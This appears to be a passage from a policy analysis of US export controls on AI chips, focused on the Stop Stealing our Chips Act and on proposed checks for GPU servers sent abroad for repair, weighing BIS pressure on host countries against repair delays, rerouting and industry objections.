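The U.S. Senate passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) on May 20, 2026. The bill tracker wtfvote.us then listed it as held at the desk in the House, meaning the House had received it but not referred it to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 on April 22, according to the same tracker.

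The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December. Eastland's report on the chip measures going into the annual defense bill names three measures, and this bill isn't among them. If Congress doesn't pass this bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Pressure on host countries

Many of these checks depend on officials in other countries. According to Legal 500, BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower export control status for the country. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

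Measures against a company that BIS suspects are easier to justify than lowering a country's status, which would also affect honest workshops and exhibitors there. If BIS moved Singapore into Country Group D:1, for example, the chip filter would clearly bar shipments there under the demonstration paragraph of TMP.

The threat alone gives Malaysia or Singapore a reason to act, but they can respond more usefully if they know which records BIS wants and what would be enough. BIS could offer faster licenses or wider exemptions to countries whose customs services record GPU serial numbers and answer its inquiries within a set time.

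### The case against tighter rules

The most direct drawback is slower repairs. A failed GPU board can interrupt work on a much larger system, so the loss may exceed the rent on one server. Companies can keep more spare parts, but they would need another authorization to stockpile them abroad because RPL doesn't allow it. Congress faced a similar problem with chipmaking machines. Eastland reports that lawmakers softened a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines to a requirement that manufacturers get US permission.

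New conditions also need a workable starting date. The November rule gave some goods already on their way 30 days to arrive, but a server in a workshop may take several months to return. A drafter could let it return under the old conditions if the owner registered its serial numbers within the first 30 days.

Owners can make the checks less effective by rerouting their servers. If Penang's workshops had to post bonds and those in another country didn't, some owners would send their servers there instead. Others might use an unregistered repair shop near home, leaving BIS with fewer records than before. Applying the same conditions everywhere would prevent some of this, but would also burden workshops in countries with little risk of diversion.

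In the longer term, buyers could choose other suppliers. Nvidia and AMD argue that overly broad restrictions could encourage China to develop its own chips faster, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Tiahrt (2026) also opposes adding measures to the defense bill that he thinks would hurt the American chip industry.

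Export controls on satellites offer a precedent. After the United States moved commercial satellites to its stricter list of military exports in 1999, European manufacturers began advertising satellites without controlled American parts. The United States eased the rules for many satellites in 2014.

But the satellite rules affected every sale, while a serial-number list for repairs affects a few trips in a server's life. A customer is unlikely to give up Nvidia's chips and software over a list that takes an hour to prepare. A month's wait for each repair, or a bond for half the server's value, could matter much more, especially to a small cloud company that can't afford spare servers.

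The benefits are also uncertain. The public prosecutions so far concern false buyers rather than false repairs, so a strict repair rule wouldn't have stopped those schemes. This is a good reason to start with immediate notices, GPU serial numbers and checks on return, which would put little burden on honest owners and show how many servers don't come back. BIS could then use that figure to decide whether bonds or approved workshops are worth their cost.
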